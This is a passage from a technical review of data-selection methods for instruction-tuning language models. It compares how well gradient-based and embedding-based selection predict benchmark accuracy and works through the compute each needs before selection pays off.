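Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on four models and five tasks. The average correlation between a group's position and its query loss was 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for LESSER and 0.06 for RDS+. With only ten groups, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, but an average of 0.89 over many cases leaves little doubt that gradient scores predict query loss, as they are meant to.

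In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the groups that LESS ranked as closer generally had higher accuracy on four of the five tasks. But GTR's closest group beat LESS's closest group on four of the five tasks, despite having a much higher query loss. A developer choosing between those two groups by query loss would usually have picked the worse one.

Query loss may predict accuracy better within one feature than between features because a feature's closest and farthest tenths differ greatly in relevance, which affects both loss and accuracy. The closest tenths for two different features are both fairly relevant, so other properties, such as answer length, can determine which one produces the better model.

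Small differences in loss also seem to have little effect on task performance. LESS ranked the ten subdivisions of the closest tenth roughly correctly by query loss, but their benchmark scores hardly differed.

### Lower loss with a lower score

In the experiments with budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS had the lowest query loss on every task, while RDS+ and GTR sometimes had a higher loss than random selection. The benchmark scores do not follow the same pattern. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' scores for Llama-2-7B trained on 5,000 examples.

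| Task | LESS | RDS+ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 52.9 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| BBH | 42.9 | 41.8 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K | 21.3 | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| Codex | 24.5 | 30.9 | 27.3 |

On Codex, LESS scored 1.4 points below random selection at a budget of 1,000, 2.8 below at 5,000 and 4.0 below at 10,000. The largest difference is only six problems out of 148, and the three comparisons are not independent because the LESS training sets overlap. Still, there is no sign that the lower loss improved task performance.

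Training on the query examples is the most direct way to lower the query loss. Xia and colleagues did this for 100 steps, checked the model on the same examples every ten steps and kept the best checkpoint. The table shows how the test scores changed compared with no fine-tuning.

| Model | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.7 | +6.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
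| Mistral-7B | −3.6 | −4.2 | +0.6 |

Scores fell in six of nine cases. The data that LESS selected gave better results in eight of the nine, even though it lowers the query loss only indirectly. A model can memorise nine answers, but to fit thousands of different examples it has to learn something more general. This suggests that a very low query loss is a poor goal in itself, and that LESS benefits from being unable to reach it.

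### Loss and accuracy during training

Xia and colleagues also plotted query loss and accuracy at successive checkpoints for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Across models and tasks, they found cases where a lower loss did not bring higher accuracy, which they list as a limitation of LESS. They note that perplexity tracks task performance well in pretrained models, but that the relationship is much less clear after instruction tuning.

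A developer could instead choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on the query set. This avoids the gap between loss and accuracy but makes the sampling problem worse, since with eight arithmetic problems, one answer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

In the 80-step runs by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on LESSER and LESS selections typically made over 80% of their total reduction in query loss by step 10. Those ten steps use 1,280 examples, about a quarter of the 5,000 selected.

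Accuracy can keep improving with data that adds little to this early gain. When LESS selected 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 40.5 to 42.9 on BBH and from 19.2 to 21.3 on GSM8K, but fell from 54.6 to 52.9 on TyDiQA. Nayak and colleagues found that query loss can level off or rise as the selection budget grows.

This may be because the first steps mainly teach the model what an answer should look like, and later steps teach it more about the task. The timing experiment can't confirm this because it tracked only loss. Testing the model on the benchmark every ten steps would show whether accuracy rises as early as the loss falls.

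### Newer models and a newer pool

The link between query loss and accuracy is weaker on some newer models. When Nayak and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models, LESS still ordered the groups well by query loss. But on SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Base, which were pretrained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, that order predicted scores less well on tasks such as BBH and Codex.

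On Dolci Instruct, the newer pool, LESS was again a strong predictor of query loss. Closer groups often had better benchmark scores too, and this relationship was stronger for LESS than for the other features. However, RDS+ and GTR often matched or beat LESS on this pool, so predicting the loss well did not guarantee the best score.

Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 90.3 and 92.8 on Codex with every method and budget, a difference of about four problems. A model that already solves nearly all the problems can still reduce its loss by imitating the reference programs more closely, but this can't raise its score much. On GSM8K, the same model's score fell from 82.3 to 79.7 as the randomly chosen training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

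Sorting the pool into tenths also can't show when fine-tuning does harm, as it did to Qwen3-4B-Base on MMLU-Pro, because it compares fine-tuned models only with one another. Training on the closest group can give the best result of the ten and still leave the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

### Marks for the right format

Benchmarks usually use a program to find the answer in the model's text. If the program searches for "The answer is (C)" and the model writes a paragraph ending in "so option C fits best", the model may get no credit for a correct answer.

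Zhang and colleagues found this problem on MMLU-Pro. The earlier comparison had used zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples. Many fine-tuned models did not give their answers in the expected form, so the score depended mainly on format. Zhang and colleagues switched to five-shot prompts, which include five solved examples, and retrained models on the data each method had already selected.

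In the zero-shot test, LESS led by a clear margin on MMLU-Pro with Llama-2-7B, one of its clearest advantages. That lead disappeared with five-shot prompts. With 5,000 training examples, LESS then scored 20.2, RDS+ 20.7 and random selection 20.0. The baselines' training sets had not changed, so the original lead probably came largely from teaching the model how to present its answers.

A model can also lower its average query loss by learning the fixed words around an answer. In "The answer is (C)", for example, only one token carries the answer. Learning the fixed words helps in a zero-shot test, but it helps less on BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA, where the prompt already shows solved examples. Nayak and colleagues treat each query example separately when they select data and measure loss, so part of the improvement in query loss may come from learning what the test prompt would have supplied anyway.

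Prompt format may help explain the success of the untuned Qwen3-4B-Base, in addition to the reasons Nayak and colleagues suggest. They tested fine-tuned models with a chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns, but tested the untuned model without one. The five-shot results don't include an untuned model, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

Unstable scores are another possible symptom. When trained on random data, OLMo3-7B averaged 61.5 on GSM8K at a budget of 1,000 and 70.0 at 10,000, but only 28.7 at 5,000. Models trained on random samples of the same pool are unlikely to differ that much in arithmetic ability. It seems more plausible that they often failed to finish or present the answer correctly, though confirming this would require checking their outputs.

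### Long answers

For tasks with long answers, most of the loss comes from tokens that don't decide whether the answer is right. Suppose the reference solution to an arithmetic problem has 100 tokens, and everything depends on one number:

| Model | Loss on each of 99 other tokens | Loss on the decisive number | Probability of that number | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
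| Second | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

A model can have a lower average loss than another because it imitates the wording of an answer better, and still usually get the number in that answer wrong. A gradient averaged over the answer has the same weakness. Xia and colleagues warn that this average may become less informative as answers get longer.

The loss is also computed with the correct reference text before each token. At test time the model continues from its own text, and a mistake in the second line of a solution can ruin the rest. Query loss doesn't measure how well the model avoids or recovers from such mistakes.

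The length of the training examples may matter here. Xia and colleagues point out that a model trained only on short sequences would not learn to write long ones. LESS also tended to select short examples for GSM8K and Codex, the two tasks where it had a lower query loss than RDS+ but also a lower score.

The Codex test draws ten programs per problem and counts the problem as solved if any of them passes. If each program independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance of solving the problem is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A model can therefore score higher by trying varied solutions, whereas the loss falls as the model puts more probability on the one program in the query example.

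### NICE: selecting for the score itself

A more direct approach is to replace the query loss with the score that the developer cares about, but many scores are not differentiable. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a tiny change in the model's parameters usually doesn't change which program it writes, so the gradient of the score is zero. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) lists reward models (models trained to rate answers) and language-model judges among the common scores with this problem, and recommends a solution from reinforcement learning.

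Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, use that solution, the policy gradient. Instead of one fixed answer, consider all the answers $y$ that the model might give to a query with instruction $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the score of each. The expected score is

$$J(q;\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

This changes smoothly with the parameters, because they change the probability of each answer. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is

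$$\nabla J(q;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A developer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by score. The scoring program only has to return a number. A gradient step on candidate $z$ should then raise the expected score by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla J(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

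The candidate's part of the formula still uses the ordinary loss, because the final training is still supervised fine-tuning.

The formula also shows that this change can help when many texts are acceptable, as with programs and worked solutions. The expected score gives full credit to any program that passes, so the model doesn't have to imitate the wording of one reference answer. If only one text counts as correct, the expected score is the probability of that text, and its gradient points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss. For a single query, selection by expected score would then rank candidates in the same order as selection by loss.

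If none of the sampled answers to a problem passes, a pass-or-fail score gives a gradient estimate of zero. Even after fine-tuning on 5,000 random examples, Llama-2-7B solves only about 27% of Codex problems in ten attempts. At that rate, with ten samples each, about 12 of the 16 query problems would have no passing answer and so provide no gradient. A reward model can give partial credit, but its ratings are another proxy for the result the developer wants.

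NICE might also make the query set more representative of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that it needs no reference answers if the score can be computed without them, for example by a reward model. A developer with nine solved questions may have hundreds of unsolved ones, which would represent the task much better.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, NICE outperformed selection methods based on loss, and the subsets it selected often produced better models than the full dataset did. This supports the view that part of the problem comes from using loss as the target, but it doesn't establish that NICE solves all of it. The comparisons by Nayak and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't include NICE, so they can't show whether its similarity scores would predict accuracy across the ten groups better than those of LESS.

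*ROSE* (2025) replaces the query loss with a loss on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. This loss is differentiable, so it needs no sampled answers, and it favors models that separate better answers from worse ones. Using 5% of the data, the method performed competitively with training on the full dataset and outperformed other selection methods. However, it requires a preference pair for each query, and a model can learn to prefer the better of two written answers without being able to write a correct one.

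## What selection costs and when it pays

Selecting examples takes compute that could instead go into training on more data, for longer or with a larger model, so a better score on the target task doesn't alone justify selection. To compare these options, a developer has to measure the compute for selection and training in the same unit.

### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Ivison and colleagues use the common rule of thumb that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token for a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A training step needs about $6N$ per token, because the backward pass adds $2N$ to carry the error signal back through the layers and another $2N$ to compute the gradient of every weight.

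The table applies this rule to a model with seven billion parameters and a pool of 100 million tokens, close to the 95.7 million in the LESS pool.

| Step | Tokens processed | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over the pool | 100 million | $1.4\times10^{18}$ |
| Gradients at one checkpoint | 100 million | $4.2\times10^{18}$ |
| Gradients at four checkpoints | 400 million | $1.7\times10^{19}$ |
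| Warm-up on 5% of the pool, four epochs | 20 million | $8.4\times10^{17}$ |
| Final training on the selected 5%, four epochs | 20 million | $8.4\times10^{17}$ |
| Training on the whole pool, four epochs | 400 million | $1.7\times10^{19}$ |

Computing gradients at four checkpoints takes as much compute as training on the whole pool for four epochs, since nearly all the work of training is computing gradients. The final training on the selected data takes only a twentieth as much. By this count, a developer with one target can't save compute by using LESS instead of training on the whole pool. LESS is worth using only if the selected data produces a better model or the developer uses the gradients more than once.

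LoRA reduces the compute needed for the gradients by about a third. The error signal still passes through the frozen weights, but their gradients aren't needed, so the compute falls from $6N$ to about $4N$ FLOPs per token and the four checkpoints take $1.1\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. By the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, randomly projecting one example's LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers takes another 2.2 trillion FLOPs, as much as computing gradients for about 80 more tokens. For 270,000 examples, this raises the total to about $1.4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. LoRA also reduces the compute for the final training, so the gradients still take more than 20 times as much compute as that training.

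### LESS in hours and gigabytes

Xia and colleagues timed each stage of LESS on a single A100 with Llama-2-7B. The warm-up took 6 hours, and computing the gradients took 48. Comparing the stored vectors with a query set and picking the best candidates took less than a minute.

The stored vectors take up 17.7 gigabytes, with 8,192 two-byte numbers per example at each of four checkpoints. Without the projection, the same gradients would take up about 290 terabytes.

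LESS looks better by measured time than by FLOP count. Computing the gradients took 8 times as long as the warm-up, whereas the rule gives a factor of 20. The final training uses as many examples and epochs as the warm-up, so it should also take about 6 hours. At that rate, four epochs on the whole pool would take about 120 hours, twice as long as the entire LESS procedure.

Times from different papers are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues, who use a similar pipeline on RTX A6000 cards, report 304 GPU-hours for the warm-up, 48 for the gradients and 32 for the final training. Based on operation counts, the gradients should take longer than the warm-up, unless their warm-up covered much more of the pool.

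### One budget for selecting and training

Most selection papers fix the number of training examples and ask which method gives the best model. Yin and Rush fix the total compute instead. If $C_{T(S)}$ is the compute for training on subset $S$, and $C_{v(x)}$ the compute for scoring candidate $x$, the developer must satisfy

$$C_{T(S)}+\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}C_{v(x)}\le K$$

The sum runs over the whole pool $\mathcal{D}$, however few examples the developer selects. Every FLOP spent on scoring leaves less for training.

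They describe the expected result with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

$$P(k)=P_0+(\bar P-P_0)\left(1-e^{-\lambda\,C(k)/C(|\mathcal{D}|)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the untuned model's score, $\bar P$ the highest score it can reach, $C(k)$ the compute for selecting and training on $k$ examples, and $C(|\mathcal{D}|)$ the compute for training on the whole pool. A larger $\lambda$ means the method gains more from each unit of compute. In a simulation, Yin and Rush set $\lambda$ to 5 for random selection and 10 for word counts. With a fifth of the compute for full training, random selection achieves 63% of the possible gain and word counts achieve 86%. After one full epoch, random selection has achieved more than 99%. In this simulation, a gradient method that uses a whole epoch's compute before training starts can therefore beat random selection by less than 1% of the possible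 gain, however good its choices are.

This conclusion assumes that every method's maximum score is the score from training on the full pool. But the subsets Xia and colleagues selected with LESS beat the full pool in five of nine cases. In such cases, no amount of additional random data can replace selection.

The formula also wrongly shows the curve rising before any training, because $C(k)$ includes the compute used to score candidates. Yin and Rush let the starting score vary by method when they fit the curve to their results, which may absorb part of this error, but the results from their trained models are still better evidence than the curve.

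### Results from more than 600 models

Yin and Rush trained Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3-8B, on the four sources in the LESS pool. They selected between 2.5% and 100% of the tokens at random or with BM25, GTR embeddings, perplexity or LESS, then trained for one epoch with LoRA. The targets were MMLU, BBH and IFEval, with three to five runs for each result. A 7B or 8B model computed all the perplexity and LESS scores, so these took up a smaller share of the budget when the target model was larger. From their estimates, the scoring costs as a share of one training epoch on the whole pool are:

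| Target model | Embeddings | Perplexity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 34% | 184% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5% | 18% | 98% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

BM25 takes almost no compute. The LESS figures are low because Yin and Rush counted the FLOPs for the warm-up and then scaled that count up using the times Xia and colleagues measured. Their total for LESS is $8.3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, about half of what the $6N$ rule gives.

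When the training sets were the same size, LESS selected the best data and perplexity came second. When total compute was equal, BM25 and embeddings clearly beat both on the 7B model, and the results for Llama-3-8B were nearly identical. BM25 and embeddings were still the better choice on the 13B model, although perplexity overtook embeddings on MMLU once the training set exceeded 5% of the pool. Perplexity and LESS first came out ahead on the 70B model, again with training sets above 5% of the pool.

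Yin and Rush then used curves fitted to the 7B and 13B results to estimate when perplexity and gradient scores are worth the extra compute. They estimated that the target model must be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity, and about ten times as large for gradients. The 70B runs support the gradient estimate. With a 7B scoring model, the perplexity estimate implies a target model of about 35 billion parameters, a size they didn't train.

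The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) still gives these two ratios as the thresholds at which selection is worth its compute, but they vary with the training setup. Training the final model for four epochs instead of one would make selection compute a quarter as large relative to training compute. Using one checkpoint instead of four would remove most of the gradient computation while keeping about half of the gain that Xia and colleagues measured. Both changes would lower the ratio for gradients, but targeted methods that need less compute might benefit from more epochs too.

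A smaller test with a newer model also supports low-compute sampling. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) compares methods on Qwen3-8B with a pool of 50,000 examples. The hours cover selection and five training runs, and each selected set in the table has 1,000 examples.

| Method | GPU-hours | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified random sampling | 0.58 | 0.666 |
| Mixture-then-Select | 16.58 | 0.694 |
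| Full pool | 29.17 | 0.548 |
| LESS | 70.58 | 0.548 |

Selection with LESS took about 70 hours, as long as 12 training runs on the whole pool, and the resulting model was no better than one trained on everything. Mixture-then-Select, the paper's own method, fine-tunes one model for each of eight domains to decide how much data to take from each. Choosing a good mix of domains is a different aim from finding examples of one skill, so the low score for LESS may not carry over to a single target, though the compute requirement would.

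### Sharing one gradient store

LESS can reuse the candidate gradients across several targets, so each new target requires computing only the gradients of its own query examples. Zhao and colleagues can use stored gradients to build a training set for a new target, budget or redundancy penalty in under an hour.

Yin and Rush calculated how many targets must share the compute used to build one gradient store for LESS to match the best result that any method achieved with the same compute, and how many for LESS to beat it.

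| Target model | Task | Targets needed to match | Targets needed to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 10 | 20 |
| | BBH | 10 | not reported |
| | IFEval | 5 | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 5 | 10 |
| | BBH | 5 | 10 |
| | IFEval | 2 | 5 |

These numbers are coarsely spaced, so the actual crossing points may lie between them. A company that adapts one model for twenty customers could justify the gradient store, but someone with a single task probably could not.

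Reuse is an advantage only over methods that have to score the pool again for each target. RDS+ vectors and text embeddings are as reusable as gradients. Perplexity under a model tuned on the query set isn't, and neither is TACS, the method proposed in *Let the Target Select for Itself*. TACS tunes the model briefly on the query set and scores each candidate by how much its loss falls between an early checkpoint and the last one:

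$$s(z)=\frac{\ell(z;\theta_1)-\ell(z;\theta_T)}{\ell(z;\theta_1)}$$

This takes two forward passes per candidate and no candidate gradients, but every new target needs its own tuned model and new passes over the pool. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B on the four LESS sources as separate pools, the GPU-hours for $m$ pools and $k$ targets came to

$$\text{LESS: } 46.38\,m+0.15\,mk\qquad\qquad \text{TACS: } 2.64\,k+4.21\,mk$$

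For four pools and three targets, LESS took 187 hours and TACS took 58. LESS takes fewer hours in total once there are at least seven targets with one pool, or ten with four pools. TACS needs 6.5 megabytes of storage, compared with 35 gigabytes for LESS.

TACS and LESS selected data of similar quality. On TyDiQA, TACS averaged 60.9 over the four pools, LESS 59.7 and random selection 48.1. On MMLU and BBH, the untuned model averaged higher than models tuned on either method's selections, so selecting data for those two targets would not have justified any compute.

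A shared store also carries a risk, because all its gradients come from the same warm-up run. TACS repeated LESS with six different warm-up runs and changed nothing else. Across pairs of runs, the median overlap between the top 500 candidates was 42%, and one pair overlapped by only 7%. The resulting TyDiQA scores ranged from 57.4 to 62.6. An unlucky warm-up run could therefore affect every target that uses the store, and replacing it would mean recomputing all the gradients.

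### The reply from scale

Ivison and colleagues argue that earlier experiments were too small to show when selection is worth the compute. They compared RDS+ with balanced random selection on the full Tulu 2 pool of 5.8 million examples, choosing one training set for all seven of their tasks and counting the compute for both selection and training. With training sets of equal size, RDS+ did better at every size they tested. With equal total compute, it did worse for small training sets but better once it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Between that size and 2.5 million examples, they report an average advantage of two points.

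By the FLOP rule, a forward pass over 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as two training epochs on 970,000. Selecting 326,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them therefore takes as much compute as training on 1.3 million chosen at random. (The formula printed in the paper counts the forward pass twice, which would raise the 1.3 million to 2.3 million and make the comparison harder for RDS+.) The model trained on the RDS+ selection scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the entire pool, and selection and training together took less than a quarter of the compute, counting the forward pass once.

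When selecting 5% of a pool, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute is the same whether the pool has 200,000 examples or six million. The small improvement from adding random data once the training set is large seems to matter more. RDS+ also isn't bound by the ceiling that Yin and Rush assume, since its largest selections outperform the full pool.

The compute-matched comparison doesn't include targeted methods that use little compute, which did best in the earlier study. At 326,000 examples, GTR was only slightly ahead of balanced random selection and well behind RDS+. But selection and training with GTR together take about as much compute as two epochs of training on 357,000 examples, a little over a quarter of what RDS+ needs. A developer with that compute budget couldn't run RDS+ over the whole pool with a 7B model.

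Scoring a large pool is still hard to justify for a single target and a small training set. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 H100-hours to compute RDS+ vectors for the Tulu 3 pool of 4.8 million examples, while training on 10,000 examples takes half an hour. To justify that computation, the vectors would have to be reused for many targets. With a larger training set, the 87 hours would be a modest addition, since training on 2.5 million examples took 496 H100-hours.

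LESS would have needed far more compute. With the three checkpoints that Ivison and colleagues used on the smaller pool, its gradients take nine times as much compute as one forward pass. The large experiments support selection by hidden states at scale, but because they didn't include LESS, they don't show whether gradients would be worth the extra compute.

### Working out the break-even point

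For the pool of 100 million tokens, whether LESS saves compute overall depends on how much training data its selection saves. Suppose that BM25, which scores the pool with almost no compute, needs 10% of it to produce a model as good as one trained on the 5% that LESS selects. With four epochs in both cases, LESS saves $8.4\times10^{17}$ FLOPs of training per target. Its warm-up and gradients together take $1.76\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, so the developer needs 21 targets to recover that compute.

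Alternatively, a smaller model can do the scoring. If the scoring model has about 330 million parameters, making it 21 times smaller than the target model, selection saves at least as much compute on a single target as it uses. The same calculation for other cases is in the table.

| Share of the pool BM25 needs to match 5% from LESS | Training FLOPs saved per target | Targets needed with a 7B scoring model | Largest scoring model that pays for one target |
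|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $4.2\times10^{17}$ | 42 | 170 million parameters |
| 10% | $8.4\times10^{17}$ | 21 | 330 million |
| 25% | $3.4\times10^{18}$ | 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 50% | $7.6\times10^{18}$ | 3 | 3 billion |

Using LoRA throughout would barely change these numbers, since it reduces the compute for scoring and training by about the same proportion. Yin and Rush found a ratio of ten, which falls between the second and third rows, although they trained for one epoch and counted the compute for LESS differently.

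SmolLM-135M, which selected useful data for Llama-2-7B in earlier experiments, would need $3.4\times10^{17}$ FLOPs for its warm-up and gradients, or 40% of the compute for the final training. If its selection were as good as the larger model's, using it for one target would take less total compute than using BM25 once BM25 needed slightly more than 7% of the pool for the same result.

Repeated training runs on a selected set add to the savings just as additional targets do. A developer who trains 21 times on one selected set, for instance to tune the learning rate, saves as much as one who trains once for each of 21 targets.

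Adding targets doesn't reduce the compute LESS needs relative to training on the full pool. Full-pool training doesn't depend on the target, so one model can serve every task for $1.7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. With ten targets, LESS takes $2.6\times10^{19}$ FLOPs because each target needs its own final training run. The extra compute is justified only if LESS gets better scores.

### What forward-only gradients would change

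The main objection to gradient selection is the compute it needs for backward passes at several checkpoints. Output-layer gradients, as used in LESSER, need only one forward pass and no warm-up. In the worked case, this reduces the compute for scoring from $1.76\times10^{19}$ to $1.4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, or from the equivalent of more than four training epochs on the whole pool to a third of an epoch.

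With forward-only gradients, a 7B scoring model would recoup its compute by the second target instead of the twenty-first if BM25 needs 10% of the pool to match the gradient selection. If BM25 needs more than about 13%, one target is enough. This assumes that forward-only gradients select as well as LESS, which the average scores in the LESSER experiments roughly support.

The tenfold size ratio would also fall if the two kinds of gradient selected equally good data. Yin and Rush estimate that a forward pass over their pool takes less than a fifth of the compute that LESS takes. The target model would then need to be only about twice the size of the scoring model, instead of ten times, for selection to take the same relative amount of compute. Nobody has checked this estimate with compute-matched training runs.

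Small training sets would remain a difficult case. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when LESS selects 1,000 to 10,000 examples from 197,000, feature extraction takes 97% to 99.7% of the FLOPs for extraction and two epochs of training. With LESSER, extraction still takes 77% to 97%. Perplexity, like a forward-only gradient score, needs only one forward pass, and it performed worse than BM25 and embeddings on the 7B model. A forward-only gradient score has to select clearly better data than those two methods, which take little compute, to justify even a single pass over the pool.

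Using output-layer gradients could matter more at larger scales. They take about as much compute as RDS+ vectors, so a developer who has enough compute to run RDS+ on a pool of several million examples can use them too. Ivison and colleagues couldn't compare gradients with hidden states on 5.8 million examples, but with output-layer gradients the scoring would take roughly 100 H100-hours instead of nearly a thousand.
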